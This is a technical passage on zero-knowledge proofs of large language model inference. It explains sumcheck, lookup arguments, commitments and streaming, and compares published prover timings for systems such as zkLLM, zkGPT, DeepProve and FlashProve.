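Out-of-range values, which force Sable's prover to abort, seem to be rare. Solberg looked for them in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 deliberately awkward sequences, and found none in any of the three models. Running an evaluation on the integer model would reveal any such value while the model generated its reply, before the developer began computing the proof.

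The proved score is then the integer model's score. If the developer deploys that version, the proof covers what people use, but serving is slower and, by Solberg's figures, the model loses about 1.5 points on MMLU. If the developer deploys the BF16 version, the agreement needs a safety margin at the threshold. With secret weights, the only direct evidence for how large that margin should be would be the developer's own unproved comparison of the two versions.

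## Where the prover's time and memory go

Once the model is restated in whole numbers, the developer can prove its computation one step at a time. The table shows a token's path through one layer of Qwen2.5-32B. Attention gives each token a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. The model scores each token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 (the softmax), and averages the values using those weights.

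| Step in the layer | What the prover uses |
|---|---|
| Normalise the token's list | Sumcheck for the sum of squares, lookup for the inverse square root |
| Compute the query, key and value | Sumcheck, then range checks for the rounding |
| Score the query against the keys | Sumcheck |
| Turn scores into weights | Lookups for the exponentials and the division |
| Average the values and apply the output weights | Sumcheck, then range checks |
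| Normalise again and run the MLP | Sumcheck for three matrix products, lookup for the activation function |

The prover works backwards through these steps from the reply, turning each claim about a step's output into a claim about its input. The remaining claims are about the prompt, which the verifier can read, and the weights, which the commitment fixes.

### Checking a matrix product

A matrix product C = AB gives one equation for each entry of C: C[i,j] is the sum over k of A[i,k] × B[k,j]. Checking the equations one by one would mean redoing the product, so the verifier checks a single random combination of them.

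The combination relies on reading a matrix at positions that are not actual rows. For a matrix with two rows, "row r" means (1 − r) times row 0 plus r times row 1. Setting r to 0 or 1 gives the actual rows, and r = 3 gives −2 times row 0 plus 3 times row 1. A matrix with 2ⁿ rows needs n such numbers, one for each binary digit of the row's position. Columns work the same way. Cryptographers call this folding the matrix.

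Multiply each equation by the weight that r gives to row i and the weight that s gives to column j, then add up all the equations. The result is

C(r,s) = Σₖ A(r,k) × B(k,s).

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). At r = 3 and s = 2, A folds to the row (7, 8), B folds to the column (7, 9), and C folds to the single number 121. The equation holds because 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 121. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, C would have folded to 127.

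The sum over k still has one term for each column of A, and the sumcheck protocol reduces it to a single term. In the example, the prover sends the polynomial g(X) = A(r,X) × B(X,s), which is (7 + X)(7 + 2X) = 49 + 21X + 2X². The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 121, picks a random number, say 4, and calculates that g(4) = 165. This leaves the claim that A(r,4) × B(4,s) = 165, which holds because 11 × 15 = 165. A sum with 8,192 terms takes 13 such rounds, one for each binary digit of k, and each round's polynomial sums over all values of the digits not yet fixed. After the last round, the claim about A passes to the step that produced A, and the claim about B goes to the weight commitment.

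Suppose A holds 1,024 tokens with 8,192 numbers each, and B is an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix. The model performs 1,024 × 8,192 × 8,192 multiplications, or about 69 billion. The prover only has to fold 8.4 million entries of A, 67 million of B and 8.4 million of C, or about 84 million in total. That is about 820 times fewer than the number of multiplications, and the 13 rounds add almost no work.

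The saving depends on having many tokens. The weights are four-fifths of the entries in this example, and the prover has to fold all of them even for a single token. The product for one token takes only 67 million multiplications. Proving several transcripts together spreads the folding work over more tokens. The saving is smaller for mixture-of-experts models because each expert handles only some of the tokens. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert receives an average of 256 tokens from a 4,096-token text.

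Qu, Sun and colleagues report in *zkGPT* that folding takes most of the time in matrix proofs. The standard method pads each side of a matrix with zeros up to a power of two, and often uses about four multiplications per original entry. They instead skip the zeros and precompute products for the few values a quantised entry can take. This leaves about one addition per entry, which they estimate is nearly ten times as fast. Sable avoids the padding by storing weights in blocks of 1,024 by 1,024, which fit Qwen2.5-32B's MLP matrices exactly.

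Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, gets a similar saving by folding with the powers of one random number, and proposes reusing the proof for a weight matrix in later multiplications. The folded weights depend on the random number, so reusing them requires keeping the same number. A developer that knew this number in advance could search for false outputs that pass the check at that value, so a protocol with reuse has to prevent this.

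### Why the proof still takes longer than the run

Field arithmetic uses up most of the 820-fold saving. A false matrix product can pass the check by chance with probability at most the number of folding variables divided by the field size. The worked example has 23 variables and Sable's field has about 2³¹ numbers, so the probability is at most one in 93 million. That is far too high when a developer can retry in private. Solberg therefore draws the random numbers from an extension field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. Each element consists of four ordinary field numbers, so multiplying two elements takes 16 ordinary multiplications.

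After optimisation, Solberg's GPU performs 371 billion extension-field multiplications per second. Its prefill time on the 8-bit floating-point model implies a much higher rate, roughly 280 trillion multiplications per second, because GPUs have special circuits for low-precision matrix products. At those rates, the product, with 69 billion multiplications, and its check, with 84 million, would each take about a quarter of a millisecond. The check can be somewhat faster in practice, since many of its multiplications involve an ordinary field number. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) say that in *zkLLM*, a proof system for models of up to 13 billion parameters, sumchecks for matrix products take significantly less time than the products themselves.

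Proving the matrix products alone would add little overhead. Most of the extra work comes from the intermediate values computed between them. Each rounding in Sable adds one to three numbers to the committed witness and needs at least two lookups. For a 16,384-token text, the prover commits to about 37 million numbers per token. That is far fewer than the 32 billion weight multiplications per token, but the prover must encode, hash and later fold each committed number, while an ordinary inference program soon discards them.

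Encoding takes a small part of the prover's time. Solberg's prover encodes 26 columns of 8.4 million numbers in 6.2 milliseconds, so encoding the full witness once would take about 17 of the 398 seconds needed for the 16,384-token proof. Most of the rest is spent on hashing, recomputing the witness and running the sumchecks for the lookups.

### Lookup arguments

A lookup argument shows that every value in a secret list appears in an agreed table. The small table below lists values of the function 8e⁻ˣ, rounded to whole numbers. Suppose the prover claims to have used the function three times, with the input-output pairs (1, 3), (0, 8) and (1, 3).

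| Input | Output | Input + 10 × output | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 80 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 31 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The prover commits to its list and to the counts in the last column. The verifier then picks two random numbers. One of them, here 10, merges each pair into a single value. The other, β, goes into an equation with the prover's list on the left and the table on the right:

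1/(β + 31) + 1/(β + 80) + 1/(β + 31) = 1/(β + 80) + 2/(β + 31).

In a field, 1/31 is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 31. A false pair such as (1, 4) would add the term 1/(β + 41) to the left side, and no row of the table produces that term. The prover must commit to its counts before it learns β, because otherwise it could choose counts that make the two sides agree.

Sun and colleagues built zkLLM's lookups on this equation because a GPU can compute all the fractions in parallel, whereas earlier methods had to work through the list in sequence. Their prover also commits to the fractions. Solberg's prover avoids those commitments by adding the fractions in pairs, as a tree, and proving each level with a sumcheck.

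In a field of size p, p copies of the same fraction add up to 0, so a false value repeated p times would disappear from the equation. This matters when the field is small enough for the number of lookups to reach p. Sable makes more than 300 times p lookups for a 16,384-token text, so Solberg splits them into more than 650 groups of at most 2³⁰ lookups, each with its own counts.

A lookup table needs a row for every possible input, so its size doubles with each extra bit. Sun and colleagues give the example of ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the same step also scales a 32-bit input down by 65,536, a single table would need 4.3 billion rows. Splitting the input into a quotient and a remainder replaces that table with two of 65,536 rows each. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method that cuts inputs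 into even smaller pieces of 5 to 12 bits.

Smaller pieces require more lookups. In Lasso, the lookup protocol that Qu and colleagues use, the prover mainly has to commit to 3cm + c·n^(1/c) numbers for m lookups in a regular table of n rows split into c pieces. With a table of 2³² rows, going from two pieces to four cuts the second term from 131,072 to 1,024 but doubles the count of committed numbers per lookup from 6 to 12.

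### Attention, normalisation and activation functions

Softmax is hard to put in a table because each weight depends on every score in its row: the model takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the row's total. Sun and colleagues break it down as follows:

1. The prover uses a sumcheck to prove the scores, which are the product of the queries and the keys.
2. Subtracting the same number from every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. The prover picks a number that makes the exponentials add up to 1, so no division is needed.
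3. It splits each shifted score into digits, looks up the exponential of each digit and multiplies the results. For example, e^−3.7 = e^−3 × e^−0.7, so two tables of ten rows can do the work of one table with a hundred.
4. It shows that each row of weights adds up to 1, within a tolerance. This replaces a proof of how it found the number in step 2.
5. It proves the average of the values with another sumcheck.

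In their experiments, Sun and colleagues used five 16-bit digits. The lowest three are too small to affect the exponential, so the prover only shows that they are in range. The total error was about 1%, which Sun and colleagues compare to the rounding error of ordinary 16-bit inference.

The tolerance in step 4 lets a dishonest developer slightly vary the shift, and therefore the attention output. This matters for an evaluation if small changes can change which token the model picks. Sable does not allow this. Its prover identifies the key with the highest score and looks up the exponential of each score's distance below it. Because the table has no rows for negative distances, the proof fails if any score is higher than the supposed maximum. The prover then adds up the exponentials and looks up the reciprocal of the total.

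Sable's prover also commits to fewer numbers. For each query-key pair, zkLLM's prover commits to the score, five digits, two exponentials, their product, and the fractions for the lookups. Sable's commits only to the exponential, because a sumcheck can reduce claims about scores directly to claims about the queries and keys.

Normalisation needs a square root and a division. The prover only has to supply each result and show that it is correct. For instance, to prove that the square root of 50 rounds down to 7, it shows that 50 is at least 7² and less than 8². Wang uses inequalities of this form, and Qu and colleagues prove each division or square root with a single range check. Solberg instead scales the sum of squares by a power of four until it fits in 16 bits, then looks up the inverse square root in a table of about 49,000 rows.

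Activation functions work on one number at a time, so one lookup can be enough. Sable uses a table of about 33,000 rows for SiLU, the activation function in Qwen's MLPs. Sun and colleagues avoid a separate large table by using the attention method for the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve inside SiLU and similar functions. This works because the sigmoid is a softmax over two scores, one of which is zero.

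For evaluation prompts of ordinary length, rounding needs more lookups than all these functions combined. Solberg's counts imply that attention's exponentials make up about half of Sable's lookups at 16,384 tokens but only about 6% at 1,024. Most of the other lookups check roundings and ranges. Qu and colleagues also found that range checks had become a bottleneck, and reduced them by merging neighbouring rounding steps without losing precision.

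### Commitments and proof size

The sumchecks leave the prover with claims about what committed lists fold to at random points. A polynomial commitment scheme lets the prover commit to a list and later prove such a claim. The choice of scheme largely determines the size of the proof and affects the prover's arithmetic throughout.

zkLLM uses Hyrax, a scheme based on elliptic curves. The prover multiplies each number in the list by its own fixed point on the curve and adds up the results. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two lists, so the prover can combine many claims into one and keep the proof short. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens, the whole proof is under 200 kB, and the commitment to the weights is about 10 MB.

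The scheme's arithmetic is slow. Each curve operation takes many multiplications of numbers several hundred bits long, and the scheme requires the rest of the proof to use a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements. Multiplying in that field takes 64 products of 32-bit words, where Sable's field needs one. But the field is large enough that overflow is not a practical concern, so the prover can skip many of the precautions that Sable needs.

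Sable's commitment uses only hashing and small-field arithmetic. The prover treats each column of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at twice as many points as there are coefficients. It then hashes the results into a tree, whose top levels serve as the commitment. To prove a folded value, the prover repeatedly halves the encoding, and the verifier checks it for consistency at 153 random positions.

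These spot checks make the proof large because each one reveals four numbers from every column. With 32,600 columns, the revealed numbers take up about 80 MB of the 141 MB proof for a 4,096-token text. Solberg had reduced the number of columns from 84,800 by packing data into wider ones, which added only 2.5% to the committed numbers. A longer encoding would shrink the proof further. By Solberg's soundness formula, evaluating each polynomial at four times as many points instead of twice as many would halve the number of spot checks but double the prover's computation and hashing.

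Solberg reports that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM. The commitment scheme is only part of the reason, since Sable also ran on a newer GPU and does not hide the weights. Hash-based proofs can hide the weights, as FlashProve's do at about 18.8 MB per request. Each of FlashProve's weight commitments can serve at most 688,127 batches, which is more than enough for an evaluation run.

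### One pass over a finished transcript

When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. In presenting DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues argue that a proof that imitated this process would have to either recompute the context for every new token or model the memory and check that each read returned what the program had written. Recomputing makes the proof's size grow with the square of the text's length, and proving memory operations takes a lot of computation.

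DeepProve avoids both by proving the finished text in a single pass, which works because each token in these models depends only on the tokens before it. For a 500-token prompt with a 500-token reply, separate proofs for every token would cover 500 positions, then 501, and so on up to 999, for a total of 374,750 positions. That is 375 times as many as a single pass covers. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applies one-pass proofs to the transcripts of AI agents.

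### How the cost grows with context length

The prover still has to prove attention between every token and all earlier ones in a single pass. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of query-key pairs. When Sun and colleagues timed the attention proof on its own, text length affected the time much more than model size did.

Solberg's timings allow an estimate of how much this adds. Sable took 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384 tokens and 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096. Both jobs have the same number of tokens, so the difference of 145 seconds comes mainly from the longer context. Together with the 92.5 seconds for a single 4,096-token text, the timings fit this formula:

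time ≈ 39 s + 10.1 ms × (total tokens) + 0.72 μs × (sum of the squared text lengths).

Three timings determine the three constants exactly, so the fit alone does not test the formula. However, in the fit, attention between pairs of tokens takes 49% of the proving time at 16,384 tokens, which agrees with Solberg's statement that attention is about half the work at that length. The fixed 39 seconds plausibly comes from work that every proof repeats, such as folding the weights and the lookup table.

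| 16,384 tokens divided into | Proving time | Share for query-key pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 texts of 1,024 | 217 s (estimated) | 6% |
| 4 texts of 4,096 | 253 s | 19% |
| 1 text of 16,384 | 398 s | 49% |

For short question-and-answer tests, attention between pairs of tokens therefore takes a small share of the proving time, and batching matters more. For a single agent-task transcript of 65,536 tokens, however, the formula gives a total proving time of a little over an hour, about 81% of it for attention, if the prover had enough memory.

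### Weights, witness and streaming

The weights take up the same amount of memory regardless of the text's length. Qwen2.5-32B's weights take up about 33 GiB at 8 bits each. Solberg's prover keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU one layer at a time.

The witness grows with the length of the text and soon becomes much larger than the weights. At 16,384 tokens, it takes up about 37 GB for each of the 64 layers. The prover has to process each layer at least twice, once to commit and once to prove, because the random numbers for the lookups must come after it has committed to the witness of every layer.

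Sable's prover saves only the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, about 420 MB per layer for the same text. It rebuilds the rest of each layer's witness twice, once during the proving pass and once to answer the verifier's spot checks. At 4,096 tokens, a rebuild takes 42 milliseconds per layer, so the two rebuilds add about 5 seconds to a proof of 92.5 seconds. An earlier version needed two further passes, and removing them cut proving time by 8% to 12.5%.

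With this method, GPU memory peaks at 37 GiB for 4,096 tokens and 72 GiB for 16,384, while main memory peaks at 100 and 174 GiB. FlashProve needs about 260 GB of main memory for its much larger model. zkLLM used 23.1 GB of memory for a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens.

Streaming by layer stops working when a single layer's witness doesn't fit on the GPU. The developer can then split the computation into separate proofs. *NanoZK* proves each layer separately and links neighbouring layers through commitments to the values that pass between them. DeepProve can spread the work over several machines, so each needs less memory. Wang cuts large matrices into short segments, proves each segment and merges the proofs in pairs until one is left. This design is meant to scale to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The final proof is the same size for any size of model, but for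 every merge the developer must prove that it checked the two smaller proofs correctly. Shorter segments therefore use less memory but require more merging.

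## Measured costs for small networks and models up to 13 billion parameters

Between 2021 and 2026, provers advanced from handling image classifiers to handling language models with 13 billion parameters. Their published times are hard to compare because the teams used different machines and text lengths and counted different parts of the work. Several provers also ran at least three times faster or slower when a second team tested them.

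### Small networks

zkCNN, which Liu, Xie and Zhang published in 2021, proves convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, re-ran it on a server with 192 CPU cores. A proof for the classifier VGG16 took 67 seconds and 9.6 GB of memory, and one for AlexNet took 24.6 seconds and 4.1 GB. The proofs were 345 and 273 KB, and checking either took about two milliseconds or less.

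Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Intelligence*, compared zkCNN with five general-purpose proof systems: Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2 and Plonky2. They measured how proving time and memory grew as multi-layer perceptrons, which consist only of matrix products and activation functions, became wider and deeper. They called for a custom prover for machine learning, and most of the faster systems since then have used one.

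The toolkit ezkl, which South and colleagues used for their evaluation proofs, instead compiles models into circuits for Halo2. *NanoZK* reports that ezkl took 19.3 seconds for an MLP only 64 numbers wide, on a CPU with 64 GB of memory. As the networks grew, ezkl eventually ran out of memory while compiling the circuit, before proving began.

Published times for ezkl vary widely. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) quotes ezkl's own benchmark for nanoGPT, which took 237 seconds to generate the proof and 404 seconds to generate keys. South and colleagues measured 2,781 seconds for a nanoGPT of the same size, nearly 12 times the benchmark's proof time. Differences in machine, software version and text length could all have contributed. The Jolt Atlas prover, which is based on lookups, took 14 seconds on a laptop. That is about 17 times as fast as ezkl's own benchmark and about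 200 times as fast as South and colleagues' measurement.

### GPT-2

GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, became the usual test case. ZKML, a compiler that Chen, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and Kang published in 2024, took 4,026 seconds to produce one proof when Qu and colleagues ran it with 32 threads. Their system, zkGPT, took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core server with 200 GB of memory. ZKML's proof was smaller (7.8 KB against 101 KB) but took longer to check (12.1 seconds against 0.35).

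Qu and colleagues do not state how many tokens the proof covered. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, infer from the matrix dimensions that it covered 32, which would make the proving time 0.68 seconds per token.

Two of the paper's comparisons are less informative than the one with ZKML. Qu and colleagues report that zkGPT is 279 times faster than an interactive system by Hao and colleagues, but that system's code was not public, so they added up the times given in its paper. They also ran zkLLM on an Nvidia A100 GPU, where it took 15.8 seconds for GPT-2. They argue that zkGPT uses its hardware far better because an A100 has 30 times the computing power of their CPU. That figure includes the A100's tensor cores, which are circuits for low-precision matrix products. According to Xia and colleagues, provers did not use those circuits until very recently, so the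 GPU's real advantage was smaller.

Sanjaya and colleagues measured a much longer time for zkGPT, 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens on their 192-core server, or 2.3 seconds per token. Part of the difference is that they include the time to commit to the weights, whereas the steps that Qu and colleagues list add up to 21.8 seconds without it. One weight commitment can serve every prompt in an evaluation run, so the time without it is closer to the developer's proving time per transcript. With the commitment included, proving took about 1,560 times as long as ordinary inference on the same machine, which took 95 milliseconds.

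DeepProve, which proves a finished text in one pass, is faster per token. Gailly and colleagues report that on CPU servers it proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, or 0.34 and 0.70 seconds per token. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. A similar one-pass prover, zkAgent, takes about 0.30 seconds per generated token for GPT-2 at 512 tokens, according to figures Xia and colleagues collected.

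Gailly and colleagues describe DeepProve as 20 to 60 times faster than the state of the art. The speed-up depends on whether it is measured per token generated or per token processed. DeepProve is 63 times faster than zkGPT on GPT-2 if zkGPT needs a new 21.8-second proof for every generated token, but only about twice as fast per token processed. The larger ratio is relevant for long replies, but most of it comes from avoiding repeated work rather than from faster cryptography.

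DeepProve was also slower than its published rates when Xia and colleagues tested it. They ran the GPU version on an A100 with 80 GB of memory, and a 64-token proof for Gemma 3 took 270 seconds, or 4.2 seconds per token. The published rates are peaks, and a short text spreads the prover's fixed work over few tokens. Setup took another 295 to 460 seconds, and the computer's main memory use rose from 60 GB at 64 tokens to 260 GB at 1,024.

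Jolt Atlas needs much less memory. Benno and colleagues used it to prove a run of GPT-2 in about 38 seconds on a MacBook with 16 GB of memory, but they don't report the text length, proof size or checking time for that run. To keep its lookup tables small, Jolt Atlas divides the inputs of some activation functions by four without correcting the outputs. For functions that range from −1 to 1, this can change an output by up to about 0.43. Benno and colleagues consider the error acceptable for most tasks, but a developer would have to run the evaluation on the altered model.

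### NanoZK's layer-by-layer proofs

NanoZK saves memory by proving each layer separately, in three steps:

1. The developer runs the model and commits to the list of numbers that passes between each pair of neighbouring layers. Random numbers in the commitments hide the values.
2. For each layer, the developer proves that the committed weights turn the committed input into the committed output. Attention and the MLP have separate circuits.
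3. The inspector checks every proof and confirms that each layer's output commitment is the next layer's input commitment. A chain of hashes, computed outside the proofs, fixes their order.

Keeping the hashes outside the circuit saves about 25,000 constraints per layer. Each attention or MLP proof is less than 4 KB, and the proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 KB. Because the proofs are separate, an inspector can choose to check only some layers, though this gives a weaker guarantee.

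The measurements cover much smaller models than GPT-2, whose layers are 768 numbers wide. On one CPU, proving attention took 22 seconds at width 64, 93 seconds at 128 and 184 seconds at 256. Proving a complete layer took 94 seconds at width 128 and needed more than 64 GB of memory at width 256. Proving the MLP took 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768, because the prover used the same size of circuit each time and left the spare rows empty.

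All the figures for full GPT-2 layers are projections. *NanoZK* estimates that proving one layer would take 68 seconds on a GPU, and that all 12 layers would take about 14 minutes on one GPU or 2 minutes on 12. The 68 seconds includes 25 for attention and is based on a GPU speeding up the main operation 15 to 30 times. If proving time grows with the square of the width, as the paper assumes, attention would take about 1,660 seconds on the CPU and 55 to 111 seconds on the GPU. It would take 25 seconds only if proving time grew more slowly than that and the GPU speed-up were near the top of the range.

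An earlier abstract for *NanoZK* reports a 43-second proof at "GPT-2 scale", 52 times faster than ezkl. The later paper shows that the 43 seconds covers setup and proving for a single MLP. On the same CPU, ezkl takes 19.3 seconds for an MLP of width 64 and NanoZK takes 6.3 seconds without setup, which makes NanoZK about three times faster.

### Why extra threads help little

Adding CPU cores soon stops reducing proving time. On the 192-core server, Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT got no faster beyond 16 threads, because the additional threads waited for data from main memory. Qu and colleagues had found that threads also wait for each other. The prover derives each random challenge from its earlier messages, so all threads have to finish one step before any can start the next. zkGPT reduces this waiting by combining checks from many layers into fewer, wider steps.

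Lookups cause similar waiting on GPUs. Xia and colleagues found that threads stalled at synchronisation points while the lookup program used at most 5% of the available memory bandwidth.

zkComposer divides the computation among proofs that can run at the same time. As in NanoZK, neighbouring proofs share a hidden commitment to the values that pass between them. Once the prover has made these commitments, it can work on all the proofs independently. Sanjaya and colleagues split GPT-2 into 12 proofs, one per layer, and cut the time for 64 tokens from 147.7 to 30.6 seconds on the same server. The extra commitments took only 1% to 3% of the prover's time, although the total proof size rose from 109 to 269 KB. Splitting the text as well as the layers raised the best speed-up from 4.8 to 6.8.

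On an ordinary CPU, NanoZK ran only 2.66 times faster with a separate worker proving each part of the model, because the workers competed for the processor's cache.

These methods save elapsed time without reducing the total work. A developer with thousands of prompts could also keep the cores busy by proving several prompts at once, but memory would limit this. Twelve copies of zkGPT, each running 16 threads on a 64-token text, would need about 2.9 terabytes of memory. zkComposer's other mode, which makes the partial proofs one after another and cuts peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1, may therefore be more useful in an evaluation run.

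### Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters

The largest model in zkLLM's tests was Llama-2-13B. Sun and colleagues took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove the model's computation on a 2,048-token text, or 0.39 seconds per token. Solberg adds that the one-time commitment to the weights took another 986 seconds.

Two later measurements of zkLLM on the smaller Llama-2-7B disagree by a factor of about eight. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports 388.3 seconds to generate the proof and 2.36 seconds to check it, using the public code on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. It takes the proof size of 183 kB from the original zkLLM paper and does not state the text length. Scaling the 803 seconds down in proportion to the parameter count gives about 430 seconds, so the 388.3-second result is plausible.

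Xia and colleagues report only 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens and 47.8 seconds for 2,048 on an A100. The public code starts a new process and initialises the GPU for each stage of the proof, and the two teams may have counted this overhead differently, which could explain the lower times.

The discrepancy affects comparisons with newer provers. Solberg's comparison of Sable with zkLLM uses the 803-second result. With the 47.8-second result, Sable's advantage per parameter and token would fall from 40–64 times to about 4–7 times.

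Researchers also disagree about what zkLLM proves. Gailly and colleagues say it focuses on components such as softmax, but Xia and colleagues include it among the provers they chose for end-to-end support. Text length also complicates comparisons with zkLLM. Anchuri and colleagues use it as the baseline for a much lighter check, which they timed on tables with 64 rows, presumably one per token. Xia and colleagues say zkLLM's code cannot handle prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens, so the baseline probably covered a text at least 16 times as long.

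zkLLMPoT, the system for proving a model's score on its training objective, has also reached 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues quote 131 seconds for 512 tokens on an A100, or 0.26 seconds per token, but this counts only the operations that the system covers.

Other projects aim to support many model designs. *ZKTorch* (2025) compiles a model into standard proof blocks and merges their proofs. Xia and colleagues tested it on an MLP block, where commitments took 56% of the time, and the largest model they could verify needed about 48 GB of memory. zkPyTorch, a compiler for PyTorch models, reportedly takes about 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. That is nearly 400 times zkLLM's time per token on the 13-billion-parameter model, but zkPyTorch used a single CPU core, while zkLLM ran on a data-centre GPU. Yang and colleagues built OpenLLM from reusable proofs for individual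 operations. They say its proofs are smaller and quicker to check, and that it remains competitive with interactive systems.

### The measurements side by side

The table lists the main results roughly in order of model size. Prover times exclude one-time setup where the source reports it separately, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| System and model | Measured by | Hardware | Tokens | Prover time | Memory | Proof size | Verifier time |
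|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK, one layer of width 128 | *NanoZK* | CPU | – | 94 s | under 64 GB | 5.7 KB | – |
| Jolt Atlas, nanoGPT | Benno and colleagues | Laptop | – | 14 s | under 16 GB | – | 0.52 s |
| zkCNN, VGG16 | Sanjaya and colleagues | 192-core CPU | one image | 67 s | 9.6 GB | 345 KB | 0.002 s |
| ZKML, GPT-2 | Qu and colleagues | CPU, 32 threads | – | 4,026 s | – | 7.8 KB | 12.1 s |
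| zkGPT, GPT-2 | Qu and colleagues | 16-core CPU | 32 (inferred) | 21.8 s | under 200 GB | 101 KB | 0.35 s |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | Sanjaya and colleagues | 192-core CPU | 64 | 147.7 s | 240.5 GB | 109 KB | 0.33 s |
| zkComposer, GPT-2 in 12 parts | Sanjaya and colleagues | 192-core CPU | 64 | 30.6 s | 211 GB | 269 KB | 0.27 s |
| zkLLM, GPT-2 | Qu and colleagues | A100 | – | 15.8 s | – | 126 KB | 0.54 s |
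| Jolt Atlas, GPT-2 | Benno and colleagues | Laptop | – | 38 s | under 16 GB | – | – |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | Gailly and colleagues | CPU server | – | 0.34 s per token | – | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 (270M) | Gailly and colleagues | CPU server | – | 0.70 s per token | – | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 (270M) | Xia and colleagues | A100, 80 GB | 64 | 270 s | 60 GB (main memory) | – | a few seconds |
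| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | Anchuri and colleagues | RTX 3090 | – | 388.3 s | – | 183 kB (from original paper) | 2.36 s |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | Xia and colleagues | A100, 40 GB | 2,048 | 47.8 s | – | – | – |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | Sun and colleagues | A100, 40 GB | 2,048 | 803 s | 23.1 GB | under 200 kB | – |

### Better protocols, faster hardware and smaller tasks

The comparison between ZKML and zkGPT gives the clearest evidence of progress in the protocols themselves, because Qu and colleagues ran both on CPUs with 32 threads. zkGPT was 185 times faster. Without its two main optimisations, it took 52.3 seconds, which was still 77 times faster than ZKML. Qu and colleagues credit much of that 77-fold speed-up to sumcheck-based proofs, which avoid ZKML's computationally intensive Fourier transforms. The two optimisations, which merge rounding steps and widen the circuit, made zkGPT another 2.4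 times faster.

They also report that these optimisations made the program 14.7 times faster, but that figure compares the optimised version on 32 threads with the unoptimised version on one. Using 32 threads made the unoptimised version 6.1 times faster on its own.

Changing the commitment scheme brings a smaller gain. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block once with elliptic-curve commitments and once with hash-based ones. The hash-based version cut proving time by about a third, from around 14 seconds to 9.3, and checking time from about 6 seconds to 2.4, but the proof grew from under 1 MB to 6.6 MB. The two versions also used different finite fields, so the commitment scheme may not account for all of the speedup.

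The contribution of GPUs is harder to isolate. When Xia and colleagues timed seven basic operations on a GPU and a CPU, the GPU's advantage ranged over three orders of magnitude, partly because some of the CPU programs used only one thread. No single factor can therefore convert CPU results into GPU results. Gailly and colleagues reached DeepProve's highest rate, 1,855 tokens per minute, by distributing the proof across several machines. This rate is nearly 11 times the single-machine rate for GPT-2.

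Proving times for small models are a poor basis for predicting those for large ones. If DeepProve's time per token for GPT-2 grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 36 seconds per token. zkLLM's reported time for a model of that size is 0.39 seconds per token, less than 1/90 of that estimate. zkLLM used a GPU and spread the work on the weights over 2,048 tokens.

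## Measured costs for models above 30 billion parameters

Developers have published timings for four provers on a complete pass through a model with more than 30 billion parameters: Sable, FlashProve, VerInf and Attestable's prover. A fifth, ZK-DeepSeek, is meant for a model with 671 billion parameters, but its published timings cover only parts of the computation. FlashProve is the closest to what a developer with secret weights would need, because its proofs hide the weights and Anthropic has released the code and the protocol.

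### How FlashProve works

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta has published. In each of Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, one shared expert processes every token and a router sends each token to one of 128 other experts, so only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for a given token.

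The developer first encodes the weights and publishes the commitment. This took about 39 minutes for Maverick and produced a 2.15 GB file for the developer to keep, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Anthropic's technical report. The rate was roughly 170 million parameters per second, about 13 times the rate at which zkLLM's prover committed to Llama-2-13B on an older GPU. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to prove 250 requests, so the commitment adds little time to a run of thousands of prompts. The inspector downloads about 6.5 MB once, containing the commitment and two supporting proofs.

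Pogorelec reports that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, which matches the limit of 688,127 batches if each batch has 24 requests. The limit presumably applies to batches because all the requests in a batch share one set of random checks on the encoded weights. A developer that proved its requests one at a time would therefore use up the commitment 24 times as fast.

Separate hardware runs the committed integer model over each finished transcript and proves the computation, including that the router picked the right experts. The proof covers only the experts that ran, so the amount of arithmetic to prove grows with the number of active parameters. The proof also hides which experts ran, because an inspector who collected the router's choices over thousands of prompts could learn something about the secret weights that determine those choices.

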